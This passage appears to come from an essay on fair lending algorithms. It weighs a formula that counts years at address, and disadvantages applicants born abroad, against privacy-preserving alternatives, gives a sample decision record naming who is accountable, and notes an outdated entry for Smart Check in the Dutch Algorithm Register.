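Keeping the formula is hard to defend. EU law generally allows a rule that disadvantages a protected group only if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Using years at address is probably not necessary if rent payments predict repayment better.

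The lender then has to weigh privacy against fewer mistakes. Bank statements could reveal an applicant's health or religion, and she cannot take that information back. But a wrongful refusal can also do lasting harm. The lender could avoid most of the conflict by no longer considering years at address and letting refused applicants send proof of rent payments, with everything else blacked out. Most people would then disclose nothing new. The lender would need to test this fourth option separately, because some tenants may have no proof to send.

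Other people might weigh these harms differently. Someone who cares most about protecting borrowers from debts they can't repay might reject any option that raises the number of defaults. The procedure won't remove that disagreement, but it shows what people disagree about and who has to defend the choice. The lender could record it like this:

> From 1 March 2027, we will no longer count years at address, because the old formula wrongly refused 14 good applicants born abroad for every 4 born here. Refused applicants may send proof of rent payments. The head of lending made this decision after consulting a tenants' association and a migrants' advice centre. We rejected requiring bank statements from everyone because they reveal too much. The tenants' association objected that people who pay rent in cash have no proof, so officers will accept a landlord's letter. We will review the decision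 after six months, or sooner if defaults rise by more than a tenth.

The record should name the head of lending, so that applicants and regulators know who has to answer for the decision. Somebody also has to keep the record up to date. Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, marks the system as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as better than staff at choosing cases and fairer to most groups, and omits what the pilot found.
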